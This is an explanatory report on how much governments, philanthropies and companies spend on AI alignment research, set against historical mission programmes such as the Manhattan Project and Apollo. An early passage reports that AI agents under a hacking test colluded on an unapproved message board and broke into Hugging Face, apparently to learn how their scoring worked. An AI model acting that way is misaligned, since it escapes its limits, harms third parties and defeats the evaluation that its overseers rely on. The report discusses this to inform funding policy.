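# Public funding for AI alignment research: how much, and through which agencies

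## What is alignment research, and who pays for it now?

Alignment research studies how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The field developed in a few universities, charities and company laboratories, and governments became involved late. Britain and the United States announced the first state institutes for AI safety in November 2023. Since then, some researchers and policy writers have argued that alignment is as large a scientific problem as building the atomic bomb or landing on the Moon, and that governments should fund it on that scale. Others doubt the comparison, or doubt that the field could use that much money.

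In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data sets for much of the industry. (An agent is a program that carries out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step.) METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public.

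The testers wanted to measure the agents' hacking ability within limits. The agents were skilled, but they ignored the limits and went after the systems used to measure them. Developers train and test AI systems on things they can score, which nearly always differ a little from what they want. This difference makes a weak system give odd answers, and it can lead a strong one to hack into another company.

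Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety research, which also includes interpretability, control, adversarial robustness and evaluation. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. Better interpretability tools might have let OpenAI see the plan forming before the agents acted on it. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within set limits even if it is not aligned. The limits on OpenAI's agents failed in July. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to work as intended while someone tries to make it fail, for instance by presenting a request for a weapon recipe as fiction. Evaluations, such as OpenAI's hacking test, measure what a system can do and what it tends to do.

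The distinction between AI safety and alignment matters here because funders define their scope differently. An institute that spends its whole budget testing finished models does AI safety work but may do no alignment research. Most of the sums below are for AI safety broadly. Only part of that money goes to alignment research, and nobody publishes how much.

A second confusion, more damaging in political debate, is that people use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" for two proposals with very different aims. Under one, the state builds more powerful AI or pays others to build it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended this in its 2024 annual report, which called for a race, on the Manhattan model, to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work. The administration has already asked Congress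 for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 defence request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That money is in a separate budget package whose fate was still open in mid-November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

Under the other proposal, the state pays for the science of making AI reliable, whoever builds it, and succeeds if this produces methods that any developer could use. The two proposals partly overlap, since a state laboratory that built powerful AI would want it to be safe, and methods that make AI reliable also make it more useful. They can also compete for the same researchers and chips, and a congressional vote to spend $46 billion on data centres does nothing by itself for alignment.

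### Who pays, and for what

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, probably spend the most on alignment research. They publish research papers, safety policies and reports on the risks of new models, but generally do not disclose what the research behind them costs. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, when it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team for aligning systems smarter than people, but it did not disclose the total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

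To publish a figure for its alignment spending, a company would first have to decide what to include. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful ones, but it also makes the chatbot a better product, and the same engineers work on both. Companies spend heavily on alignment if all of this work counts, but the total could be a small fraction of that if only research with no prospect of improving the next release is included. Until companies report on a common definition, any single number for "industry spending on safety" will rest on guesses about both what they count and how much research they do.

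Philanthropic funding is easier to track because funders announce their grants. The best-known funder in the field is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Early in 2025 it opened a call for technical AI safety research and planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. The call included alignment and interpretability but excluded policy research. Because this was one call from one funder, the figure is only a lower bound on private giving.

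Britain stands out among governments. The annual budget of its AI Security Institute is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The British budget works out to about $80 million a year. The institute's remit ranges from testing models for dangerous abilities to researching how to control them. Britain also funds research through two separate schemes, the Alignment Project (over £15 million at its launch in 2025) and Safeguarded AI (£59 million over several years).

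The European Union's spending is harder to estimate because its AI Office spends mostly on enforcing a law. One identifiable sum is a 2025 tender, worth about €9 million in total, for outside experts to help the office assess the risks of general-purpose models. This money pays for evaluation to support regulation. There seems to be no official total for China, but Chinese universities and state laboratories do publish safety research, so the lack of a figure doesn't show that China spends nothing.

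In the United States, the office closest to alignment research is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which assesses the safety of new AI models and works on technical standards. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but nearly all the budget papers still use CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanies the 2026 spending law. In it, appropriators directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI.

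Larger American figures are easy to misuse. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which NSF and other agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "AI". The $700 million covers AI of every kind, including its use in other sciences and studies of its economic effects. Some of it surely pays for work on robustness or interpretability, but citing the whole sum as American spending on safety would greatly overstate that spending.

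| Payer | Sum | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | No published total | – | Safety research sits inside general research spending | – |
| Philanthropy: one call by Open Philanthropy | About $40m planned | Five months of 2025 | Technical AI safety research | Open Philanthropy |
| US: CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | AI research, standards and testing | Federal Budget IQ |
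| US: all AI work at NIST, CAISI included | At least $55m | Fiscal 2026 | AI research and measurement science, much of it not about safety | Federal Budget IQ |
| US: NSF | Over $700m | Each year | AI of all kinds | NSF |
| UK: AI Security Institute | About $80m (eight times CAISI) | Each year | Model testing and safety research | ABC News |
| EU: AI Office tender | About €9m | Total, from 2025 | Risk assessment for enforcing the AI Act | European Commission |
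| China | No official total | – | – | – |

### CAISI's budget and the bills to raise it

Ten million dollars is very little for CAISI's tasks, and the office is poorly equipped to spend even that. ABC News reported on 8 November that the office had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear for the independence of its findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring more money.

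OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the office more money. In April the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the House appropriators, asking Congress to exceed both the $55 million for NIST and the $10 million for CAISI. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the Institute for Progress and the software company Workday. They named no target and argued mostly from competitiveness and public trust, mentioning interpretability once, in a list.

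In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into permanent law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and it often appropriates less than the authorised amount.

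Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" for the duties it gives the office. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs to do its job. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favoured more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill later. A second amendment, to remove a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI may hire, was also withdrawn for much the same reason. Proposals for this one small office ranged from $10 million to $100 million, and the member who proposed the highest figure could not yet put a cost on the work. This suggests the debate is still at an early stage, and a programme a hundred times larger would need a much better estimate.

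Six months later, the sum has not changed, though the 2027 budget could have changed it. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration proposes to cut the institute from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. Two thirds of the cut comes from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, but most laboratory lines would shrink too, including quantum research (from $90 million to $62 million) and biotechnology (from $57 million to $38 million). AI is the only line with a programme increase. Its funding would rise from $56 million to $73 million, and its posts from 93 to 127. The administration clearly favours AI measurement and standards in general, but CAISI has to compete with others for that money.

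Congress has not agreed to any of this. In May, the House Appropriations Committee adopted its version of the relevant bill by 32 votes to 28, with a 31 per cent cut for a group of science agencies that includes NIST, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee printed a draft on 12 November that is more generous overall. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) puts the bill at $81 billion, against $78 billion for 2026, and lists AI among the fields the committee wants to support at NIST and NSF. By mid-November the chair, Susan Collins, had not announced when her colleagues would debate the draft.

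The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Bradley's *Federal Funding Intelligence Brief (September 10, 2026)* (2026). The law keeps military construction spending largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which draws on analysis by the Congressional Research Service. Stopgap laws normally treat other programmes the same way, so CAISI's ceiling is almost certainly still $10 million, the figure the Associated Press used in November.

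The annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures into law at the end of the year, had not changed it either by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to use that bill to limit chip exports to China, which is a separate issue.

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that the old Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so Obernolte's would have to start again. In June he was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader AI framework that would have put CAISI into law. By November, according to Lau and colleagues, Politico had reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte on the safety of the most advanced models, and might go ahead without him. More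 than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

Several of the incoming members' plans would give NIST more to do. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists a proposal by Senator Mark Warner for a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models, and one by Representative Josh Gottheimer for NIST standards on the secure use of AI agents. The firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A bill that creates a new duty also brings no staff until appropriators fund them in a separate bill, a problem Obernolte had already run into in June.

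### Next to the Genesis Mission and the data centres

Federal funding is very different for AI programmes the White House wants. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House Science Committee that the government would put $5 billion into it (Kovac, 2026: *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money comes from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios also told the committee that total federal research funding would decline in 2027. Some of the $5 billion may therefore be existing research money redirected to the mission.

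Eleven companies also pledged a combined $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing in October, according to MeriTalk. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, accounts for $1 billion of that, and its rival AMD for $500 million. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. Those three frontier AI companies have therefore pledged $500 million to help scientists use AI, but they don't disclose how much they spend on aligning it.

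The programme funds attempts to get more out of AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists $159 million for twelve larger projects, in a first-year portfolio of 297. The twelve include a computer simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures for engineering crops, and a system for mapping underground heat. These may all be excellent uses of public money. The twelve awards average about $13 million, more than CAISI's ceiling for a year.

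Industry's spending on data centres is far larger still. Tom's Hardware (2026) added up company plans after the first-quarter results and put the 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77 per cent on the year before. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July, so the final sum is likely to be higher. The figures compare with CAISI's $10 million as follows.

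| Item | Sum | Multiple of CAISI's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80m a year | 8 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100m a year | 10 |
| Company pledges to the Genesis Mission | $2.4bn | 240 |
| Federal commitment to the Genesis Mission | $5bn | 500 |
| Capital spending of four technology companies | About $725bn in 2026 | 72,500 |

At the rate in the last row, the four companies spend CAISI's annual ceiling roughly every seven minutes.

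This ratio is a poor measure of neglect, partly because it compares one office with a whole industry. Adding NIST's entire AI line, the British institute, the Open Philanthropy call and the European tender brings the total to around $185 million, or $1 for every $4,000 of capital spending. This total mixes different periods and includes NIST work that has little to do with safety. It also leaves out other philanthropists, defence research, the two British grant schemes and whatever part of NSF's $700 million should be counted.

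The two amounts in the ratio also pay for different things. Capital spending goes to buildings, power equipment and chips that last for years and serve search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers as well as AI. Amazon's also includes warehouses. Alignment money goes mainly to salaries and rented computing, and nobody thinks it needs to match capital spending dollar for dollar. Comparing research with research would be fairer, but companies don't publish what they spend on making models more capable or on making them safe. Without those figures, outsiders also can't check whether companies meet the demand from some leading scientists that a third of AI research budgets go to safety.

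The missing figure for company spending could change the total more than all the public figures combined. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier companies together spend $1 billion a year on safety research. Industry would then be spending more than five times as much as all the payers in the $185 million total combined, and the ratio of capital spending to safety research spending would fall from about 4,000 to one to about 600 to one. That gap would still be enormous, but the case for public money would have to rest less on how little anyone spends and more on the research that companies will not pay for or will not share.

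The Genesis multiples also have weaknesses. They compare a $5 billion commitment, whose yearly spending is unclear, with CAISI's $10 million for a single year. The company pledges consist of tools and computing, which cost the donor less than their list price. The multiples also leave out in-kind support for safety. Under voluntary agreements during the Biden years, leading companies shared details of their models with CAISI's predecessor, and such access can be worth more to a testing office than a large sum of cash.

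## Why did some large government research programmes succeed and others fail?

People who want governments to fund alignment on a large scale usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Both were mission programmes, meaning state research programmes with one stated goal, their own budget and a deadline. People remember them because they worked. For decades, politicians have used their names to promote programmes on cancer, energy and other problems, but those programmes have been less successful.

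In 2009, some members of Congress were promoting a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report published that June, compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research since the 1973 oil embargo. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion over five budget years, Apollo $98 billion over 14, and energy research $118 billion over 35. Energy research had received more in total than Apollo, though at a slower rate, and the country still imported more than half its oil. The amount spent therefore cannot fully explain why the Manhattan Project and Apollo succeeded.

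### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. German chemists had discovered fission at the end of 1938. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes the field in 1939 as still table-top science. For about two years, a small government committee on uranium got little done. British calculations then persuaded American officials that a usable bomb was possible. The Army took over in 1942 and exploded a plutonium device in New Mexico in July 1945. American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan the next month.

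The main difficulty in building an atomic bomb was getting the material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which must be made in a reactor, or uranium with a very high share of the rare variant uranium-235, which is chemically almost identical to ordinary uranium and so very hard to separate from it. In 1942 nobody could make more than traces of either, and nobody knew which method would work in a factory. General Leslie Groves took command that September because his superiors thought his predecessor was too slow. He paid for several methods at once.

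The Manhattan Project pursued three ways of enriching uranium in parallel at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. One plant separated the two kinds of uranium with magnets, and another pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Groves put these two methods into production, according to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*. A third plant used heat. By 1945 the engineers were running the plants in series, each enriching the output of the one before. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State were also making plutonium. The Army spent $27 million on heavy-water plants in case the graphite in those reactors didn't work, but hardly needed them.

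Some of these bets failed. The physicist Jesse Beams received much of the early money for a centrifuge, which separates the two kinds of uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The machine broke down after short runs, and the Army dropped it in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. Six months later, staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had designed. They switched to implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. Either failure could have ended a project with only one route to the bomb.

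Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the $1.89 billion that the government had spent by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge received 63 per cent, Hanford 21 per cent and Los Alamos 4 per cent. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost of the first four bombs at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, a figure that is high because it includes the cost of building a new industry.

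Companies built and ran most of that industry. Groves first hired the chemical company DuPont to extract plutonium from reactor fuel, and DuPont ended up building the reactors too, according to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes in several countries. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone would not have produced a bomb. Wellerstein thinks this also explains why Germany never came close. German physicists never got from the laboratory to industrial production, though they were not hopelessly far behind in theory.

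The Manhattan Project went far over budget. According to Stine, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science administrator, guessed $400 million, and the final cost was about five times Bush's figure. Very few members of Congress knew what the money was for, and the War Department turned away those who asked. A civilian programme with annual budget hearings would have had trouble surviving such an overrun.

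### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. NASA could respond quickly because its engineers had been studying a Moon landing since 1959. It managed the programme itself and hired companies such as Boeing, North American Aviation and Grumman to build the hardware. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Five more landings followed, the last in December 1972.

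Estimates of Apollo's cost vary with what they include. Stine uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion, unadjusted for inflation. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Most of the gap probably comes from ground facilities, salaries and overhead, which make up $5.2 billion of the larger figure. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, because design and testing cost more than flying. NASA had the money when the hard engineering problems came up, which has been true of few of its programmes since. The Planetary Society thinks this helped NASA meet the deadline.

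In 1962 NASA's engineers compared ways of getting to the Moon and chose one, rather than building several ships and picking the best. In their chosen method, a small lander goes down while the main craft stays in orbit. They then managed risk through backup systems and a great deal of testing. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA redesigned the capsule and continued the programme.

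Many Americans at the time thought Apollo was an extravagance. NASA's budget fell steeply from its mid-1960s peak, and in its 1973 budget proposal the agency said it had met its objectives and needed no more money for Apollo.

### The 0.4 per cent figure

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 per cent of the American economy in their most expensive years, according to Stine. Their average share was about half that or less. Advocates of new mission programmes often cite the peak figure as if it were each programme's usual share. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) says that both programmes consumed 0.4 per cent "annually", which it equates to $100 billion a year today.

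The average can be calculated from the yearly figures in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. American output totalled about $1,049 billion from 1942 to 1946, and the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or 0.21 per cent of that. The averages for Apollo below are based on total output of $12,347 billion from 1960 to 1973.

| Programme | Cost in money of the time | Share of GDP in peak year | Average share of GDP |
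|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2bn | 0.4% | 0.21% |
| Apollo, 1960–73, lower NASA total | $19.4bn | 0.4% | 0.16% |
| Apollo, 1960–73, Planetary Society total | $25.8bn | – | 0.21% |

The averages are slightly rough because government budget years do not match calendar years, but a separate calculation supports them. In *Project Apollo 1960*, a spreadsheet for the Planetary Society, Dreier works out that a programme with Apollo's share of the economy would have cost $655 billion in 2020. Over 14 years, that is $47 billion a year, or about 0.22 per cent of 2020 GDP.

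Stine dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, which is almost certainly a mistake. The project had spent most of its money by the end of 1945, and its employment had peaked at around 125,000 in June 1944. Her own percentages also fit an earlier year better. She puts the peak at 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP, which is consistent only if federal spending was about 40 per cent of GDP. It was roughly that in 1944 and 1945, but had dropped to about a quarter by 1946. The 0.4 per cent figure is probably right for 1944 or 1945.

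A new programme funded at the peak rate of 0.4 per cent of American GDP would have cost $123 billion in 2025, while one funded at the average rates in the table would have cost between $48 billion and $65 billion. The peak rate is relevant to how much a country can spend in a single year of emergency, but multiplying it by the length of a whole programme gives roughly double what either earlier programme actually cost.

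### The Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed

Two later successes were smaller and more open. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy led it in the United States. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for a laboratory near Cambridge that did about a third of the sequencing, and centres in France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. The partners announced the finished sequence in April 2003, two years early, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

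Biologists had known how to read short stretches of DNA since 1977, so the planners of the Human Genome Project mainly had to make the process cheaper and faster. They started by mapping the chromosomes and practising on smaller genomes, including those of yeast and a worm. They also set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters, which any laboratory could check. In 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to finish first, and the public project sped up. It was declared finished in 2003, when it had read as much of the genome as the machines of the time could. About 8 per cent was still missing, and other researchers filled in nearly all of that in 2022.

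Operation Warp Speed was much faster. In May 2020 the US government promised 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. The health and defence departments ran the programme together, under a former vaccine executive and an army general, and it cost roughly $18 billion. They backed six vaccines. Two used messenger RNA, which carries genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, two carried such instructions in a harmless virus, and two contained the viral protein itself.

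The government also ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies could therefore start making them during the trials, and taxpayers would bear most of the loss if a trial failed and the doses had to be thrown away. Pfizer took no public money for development, but it had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable once regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022. The remaining two never won American authorisation.

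The vaccines arrived on time, but vaccination started slowly. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about three million had received a first dose by then. Scientists developed the vaccines quickly in large part because of earlier research. Researchers had been studying the spike protein of related viruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and they had learned how to hold it in the shape a vaccine needs. Moderna and government scientists settled on a design within days of seeing the new virus's genetic code.

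### Four programmes that fell short

In January 1971 President Nixon asked for the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, with about $1.6 billion over three years, and let the director of the National Cancer Institute submit his budget directly to the president. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. But nobody yet knew what made a cell cancerous, and Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing without Newton's laws of gravity.

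The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke, though earlier detection and better treatment have helped. The institute spent heavily on searching for viruses that cause cancer in people and found few, but the work on animal viruses helped biologists discover the genes that drive cancer. Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call the war on cancer a failure, since doctors can now treat many cancers and know much more about all of them. But it did not achieve what its promoters had promised in the time they set.

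Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 and gave it ten years and roughly $400 million. Researchers on loan from the big electronics companies worked at a new institute in Tokyo. They planned to build computers that would reason from facts and rules, using many processors at once, and would eventually understand speech and translate languages. The project alarmed American officials, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, started its own Strategic Computing Initiative in response.

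The Tokyo institute built its parallel machines, which drew logical inferences at speeds near the low end of the planners' target range. By then ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that hardly anyone needed special hardware for logic. The promised speech and translation systems did not appear. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away.

The American synthetic fuels programme also lost to a cheaper alternative. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the Iranian Revolution, to get companies to turn coal and shale into oil and gas. The targets were the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. The corporation could initially offer up to $20 billion in loan and price guarantees for large plants that companies thought too risky. The chemistry was old, and Germany had used it to fuel most of its wartime air force from coal.

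Oil cost more than $30 a barrel in the early 1980s but fell below $15 in 1986, which made the plants uneconomic. The corporation closed that year after backing only a handful of projects. Stine also blames environmental problems, poor administration and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its first two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said that scientists could simulate a whole human brain within a decade. More than 100 institutions took part. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. They objected to its narrow focus and to how Markram's team ran it, and many also thought that scientists knew far too little about the brain to simulate one.

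Mediators largely upheld the complaints about the Human Brain Project's management, and Markram lost his leading role in 2015. His successors turned the project towards brain atlases, software and shared computing for other researchers, and neuroscientists still use some of these. The project closed in 2023, having spent about €600 million without simulating a human brain.

### What scholars think makes the difference

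The economist Richard Nelson asked in a 1977 book, *The Moon and the Ghetto*, why a country that could put men on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts. He accepted that political priorities mattered but thought that much of the difference lay in what people knew how to do. Countries spend a great deal on both medicine and education, but *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) points out that doctors had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, while there had been little progress in how people educate children.

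Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, turned this observation into three rules for technological fixes, which they published in *Nature* in 2008. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes the rules as a guide to where policymakers should invest and what they should expect in return. According to the blog post *Three rules for technological fixes*, Nelson and Sarewitz's main example was the contrast between vaccinating children and teaching them to read.

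The first rule is that the technology itself must cause most of the effect. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the home. The second is that people must be able to judge the effects by criteria that few people dispute. Doctors can count cases of measles, but teachers argue about what good reading is. The third is that research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists, as vaccine research has since the eighteenth century. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz later formalised the rules and recommended them as a first screen in a longer process of choosing between technologies.

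Stine stresses that the government was the only buyer of atomic bombs and Moon rockets, so neither had to be cheap, while energy technology has to sell to companies and households that already have something that works. She also finds that energy research had at least three goals, which sometimes conflicted: a diverse supply, commercial success and environmental protection. The bill for a new Manhattan Project had the same weakness. Its seven goals included nuclear fusion, alternative technology vehicles that cost at most 10 per cent more than comparable models, and a carbon store with at most a 1 per cent chance of leaking over 5,000 years. In June 2009 the House rejected the bill, offered as an amendment, by 256 votes to 172.

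In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) reject the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as models for climate technology. In both programmes, a central manager could specify a solution and the government would use it. Cutting emissions requires millions of firms, farmers and households in many countries to adopt a wide range of technologies, and many will do so only if the price is low enough. Mowery and his colleagues look instead to American policy in agriculture, medicine and information technology, where public research ran alongside private investment for decades and the government also helped new technologies spread.

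Most advice on government research programmes recommends tolerating failure and keeping political support steady. *US Technology and Innovation Policies* (2004), from the climate policy organisation C2ES, recommends backing a range of options, accepting that some will fail, and protecting programmes from short-term political pressure. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll explain why this advice is so hard to follow. They studied six federal programmes to develop commercial technology, including synthetic fuels, the space shuttle and a supersonic airliner, and judged four to be almost complete failures. Only NASA's work on communications satellites clearly met its aims and justified the effort.

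Cohen and Noll trace the failures to elections. Laboratory research creates few jobs in any one congressional district, so legislators prefer to move on to large demonstration plants before the technology is ready. Once construction starts, the district and the contractors depend on the plant, and Congress keeps funding it even after the engineers or economists have given up on it. Overly steady funding can therefore do as much harm as losing funding altogether.

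Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, helps show the effect of political urgency. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projects about $105 billion for Artemis. Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after Kennedy's speech. Artemis has been official policy since 2017 but had not landed anyone by March 2026. The goal is almost the same and the engineering is now much better understood, so money and urgency must explain a good deal of the delay.

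These writers' lists differ, but five conditions recur: the underlying science is mature, people can test whether the programme has met its goal, there is one customer, managers can tolerate the failure of some approaches, and political support lasts. With hindsight, the eight programmes compare on these conditions roughly as follows.

| Programme | Mature science | Testable goal | One customer | Parallel routes | Lasting support | Result |
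|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few | Until the landing | Met |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | No | Some | Yes | Met, with gaps |
| Operation Warp Speed | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met, slow delivery |
| War on cancer | No | Only over decades | No | Yes | Yes | Slow progress |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | Partly | No | Few | Yes | Machines nobody needed |
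| Synthetic fuels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| Human Brain Project | No | No | No | Some | Weakened | Missed |

The first two conditions best separate the successes from the failures. Lasting support is a poor guide, since two of the failures, the war on cancer and the Fifth Generation project, also had it. A single customer seems to matter most where the product has to compete on price. The Human Genome Project had thousands of users but no customer in the ordinary sense, and it did well because its product was free.

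### Cases that break the list

The Soviet Union also tried to land a man on the Moon. Its engineers had launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit, so the science was at least as mature as NASA's. The country had the same testable goal, and the state was the only customer. It also had more parallel routes than NASA, because rival design bureaus under Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei worked on competing rockets and spacecraft. But the N1 rocket, which the landing depended on, failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, and the government then abandoned it.

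Parallel routes probably made things worse for the Soviet moon programme, because backing several routes helps only when each gets enough money for a fair trial. Groves could pay for every plant he wanted, while the Soviet bureaus were competing for too little money and too few good engineers. The N1's builders had no stand for firing the whole first stage, with its 30 engines, before a flight. NASA built such stands for its Saturn V rocket and found many faults on the ground.

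Political support is hard to test as a condition for success because almost any failed programme has had a late start, a budget cut or a hostile minister. The Soviet leadership, for example, approved a Moon landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, so a defender of the list could fairly argue that the Soviet programme lacked proper support. But if analysts decide whether support was sufficient after they know the result, the condition will always appear to hold.

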